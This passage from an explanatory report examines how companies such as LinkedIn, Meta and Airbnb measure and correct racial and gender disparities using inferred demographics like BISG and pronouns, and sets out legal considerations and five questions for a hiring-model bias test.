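4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of being Black, and the system recommends the first and third for a job. The probabilities of the two recommended members add up to 0.9, and those of all three add up to 1.2, so the estimated recommendation rate for Black members is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 75%. A real test would use the same calculation with far more people.

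LinkedIn members can opt out, and the company deletes the individual records after each test. It doesn't use the estimates to change how its systems treat a member. The tests need legal approval and a minimum number of people. LinkedIn excludes residents of some states because of local privacy laws, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

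Osoba and colleagues tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial differences, which is only modest evidence that the systems are fair. In the second test, LinkedIn would report a difference only if the groups' confidence intervals didn't overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. The intervals also don't account for errors in the race estimates, and including people whose names and addresses reveal little about their race tends to shrink the measured gap. The encryption protects members' privacy but doesn't make BISG more accurate.

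### Meta and Airbnb

Meta (2021) announced that it was exploring the use of surnames and ZIP codes to estimate racial differences in how its products worked. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) describes the approaches the company was piloting. Miranda Bogen also co-wrote *Awareness in Practice* and the lending study, so these accounts aren't fully independent.

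The following year, Meta invited Instagram users to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey (Meta, *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy*, 2022). The survey split each encrypted answer among several organisations so that none of them, including Meta, could read it, according to Meta's *Responsible AI*.

Meta went beyond testing and changed how it delivers housing ads. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the system it built under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department repeatedly measures an ad's audience during a campaign and tries to bring that audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see the ad. Meta applies a 50% threshold to its BISG estimates, according to Guidehouse, the outside firm that checked its compliance. As in other uses of BISG, the choice of threshold could affect the result.

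Meta had an unusually clear legal reason to correct its system using estimated race, because it had settled a federal discrimination case. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Another company can't safely assume it may do the same voluntarily, especially now that the federal government opposes many attempts to balance outcomes by group.

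Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts rejected guests because of their perceived race. Perceived race suits this purpose better than self-reported race, as it can in a hiring audit. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, an outside research partner estimated guests' perceived race. Airbnb encrypted the data it exchanged with the partner and grouped records to make individual guests hard to single out. Bogen and colleagues linked Airbnb's work to reports of discrimination on the platform, so public pressure seems to have partly motivated it.

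### LinkedIn's use of gender

LinkedIn has also used inferred gender to change the order of recruiters' search results. As Bogen and colleagues explain, the company already inferred gender for advertising, then used it to give every page of results the same proportion of women as the whole pool of suitable candidates. If the pool has 80 men and 20 women, each page of 20 shows 16 men and 4 women. This stops women from being concentrated on the last page, but a candidate's inferred gender can affect where they appear, so the practice is much closer to using gender to make decisions than to using it for testing.

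Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) write in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that the company is cautious about using demographic data to correct a model because law and policy provide no clear process for doing so. LinkedIn therefore first looks for the cause of a gap and tries to fix it without group data, for example by collecting better training data.

As a last resort, the researchers would generally prefer to adjust predictions after training, because the effects of such an adjustment are easier to see. That doesn't necessarily make it easier to defend in court. Many lenders and their lawyers would worry more about it than about comparing finished models, because it can make a person's result depend on their group.

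Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) recorded in an inquiry into targeted advertising that LinkedIn inferred the gender and age of members in Europe from their profiles. LinkedIn added a pronoun field in 2021 (Fortune, 2021) and reportedly uses pronouns along with first names to infer gender. But there seems to be no published account of LinkedIn or any other company using pronouns in fairness work because its lawyers had ruled out using gender. Some companies may do this privately, since they have little reason to publicise it.

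### The lawyer and the practitioner

A lawyer reviewing a proposed bias test has to consider how the records would look in court. If nobody who built the model had access to gender, the company can easily answer an accusation that someone used it. Otherwise, the company may have to explain every change the modellers made.

The lawyer also can't assume that the company will fix a problem it finds. At the lenders in the 2026 study, executives could keep a model against the fairness team's advice. A known gap left in place would look bad in court, so the lawyer has good reason to ask, before approving the test, who will act on the results.

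The practitioner has to consider whether anyone will find the gap without the data. Rejected applicants can't see the selection rates, and a careful review of the model's inputs may not reveal the gap either.

Group data can also show that the model isn't the main thing to fix. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* describes a health care team that found a model predicted worse sepsis outcomes for people who spoke English as a second language. Part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection. If the team had deleted the language field to avoid discrimination, it might never have learned this.

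The practitioner has the better argument about whether to test, but the lawyer is more persuasive about who should have access to group data. A company can meet most of the lawyer's concerns by keeping that data away from modellers and deciding in advance who must respond to a bad result. It can't meet the practitioner's concern unless someone is allowed to examine the data, and replacing gender with pronouns doesn't help with either concern.

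### Five questions for the hiring case

The fairness team and the lawyers could have avoided much of the confusion by discussing the following questions in order, starting with what the team wants to do rather than which data column it wants to use.

**1. What will the team use the data for?** The team wants to compare selection rates after the model has chosen 2,500 applicants, which is testing. Using the results later to pick a new model for the next round would be correcting, which needs a separate legal review. If anyone wants to put pronouns into the model or adjust scores by pronoun, the lawyers should say no at this point.

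**2. Which laws apply?** This is a hiring decision, so the team needs to check federal and state employment law, state privacy law and, for applicants in New York City, the audit rule. The American ban on asking about sex in credit applications doesn't apply. In Paris and London, the team needs a lawful basis under data protection law and has to tell applicants about the test.

**3. Could the company lawfully collect the real attribute?** The company has already collected gender, so the team should use that field and keep pronouns for questions about applicants who enter they/them. If the company had only old applications without a gender field, the team might reasonably check pronouns first and then survey a sample of applicants.

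**4. Who sees the data?** The employer should give the gender and pronoun records to a small testing team and keep them out of the scoring system. The software company's modellers need to know the selection rates and which inputs contribute to the gap, but not each applicant's gender. If they use a bias estimator, it should round its results and limit the number of runs. Recruiters can get the pronouns after selection, when they need to write to people.

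**5. What will the company write down?** Before the test, the company should record the purpose, the data and the size of gap that will trigger an investigation. It should also name someone with the authority to suspend the model. Afterwards, it should record the ratio, the likely cause of any gap and the alternatives it considered.

In this case, the file would show that the original has a ratio of 0.75 and that an equally accurate replacement has a ratio of 0.93. If an executive wants to keep the original, the company should require a written reason before the next round of hiring. The lawyers may not like having that document, but the executive should find it difficult to justify the choice in writing.
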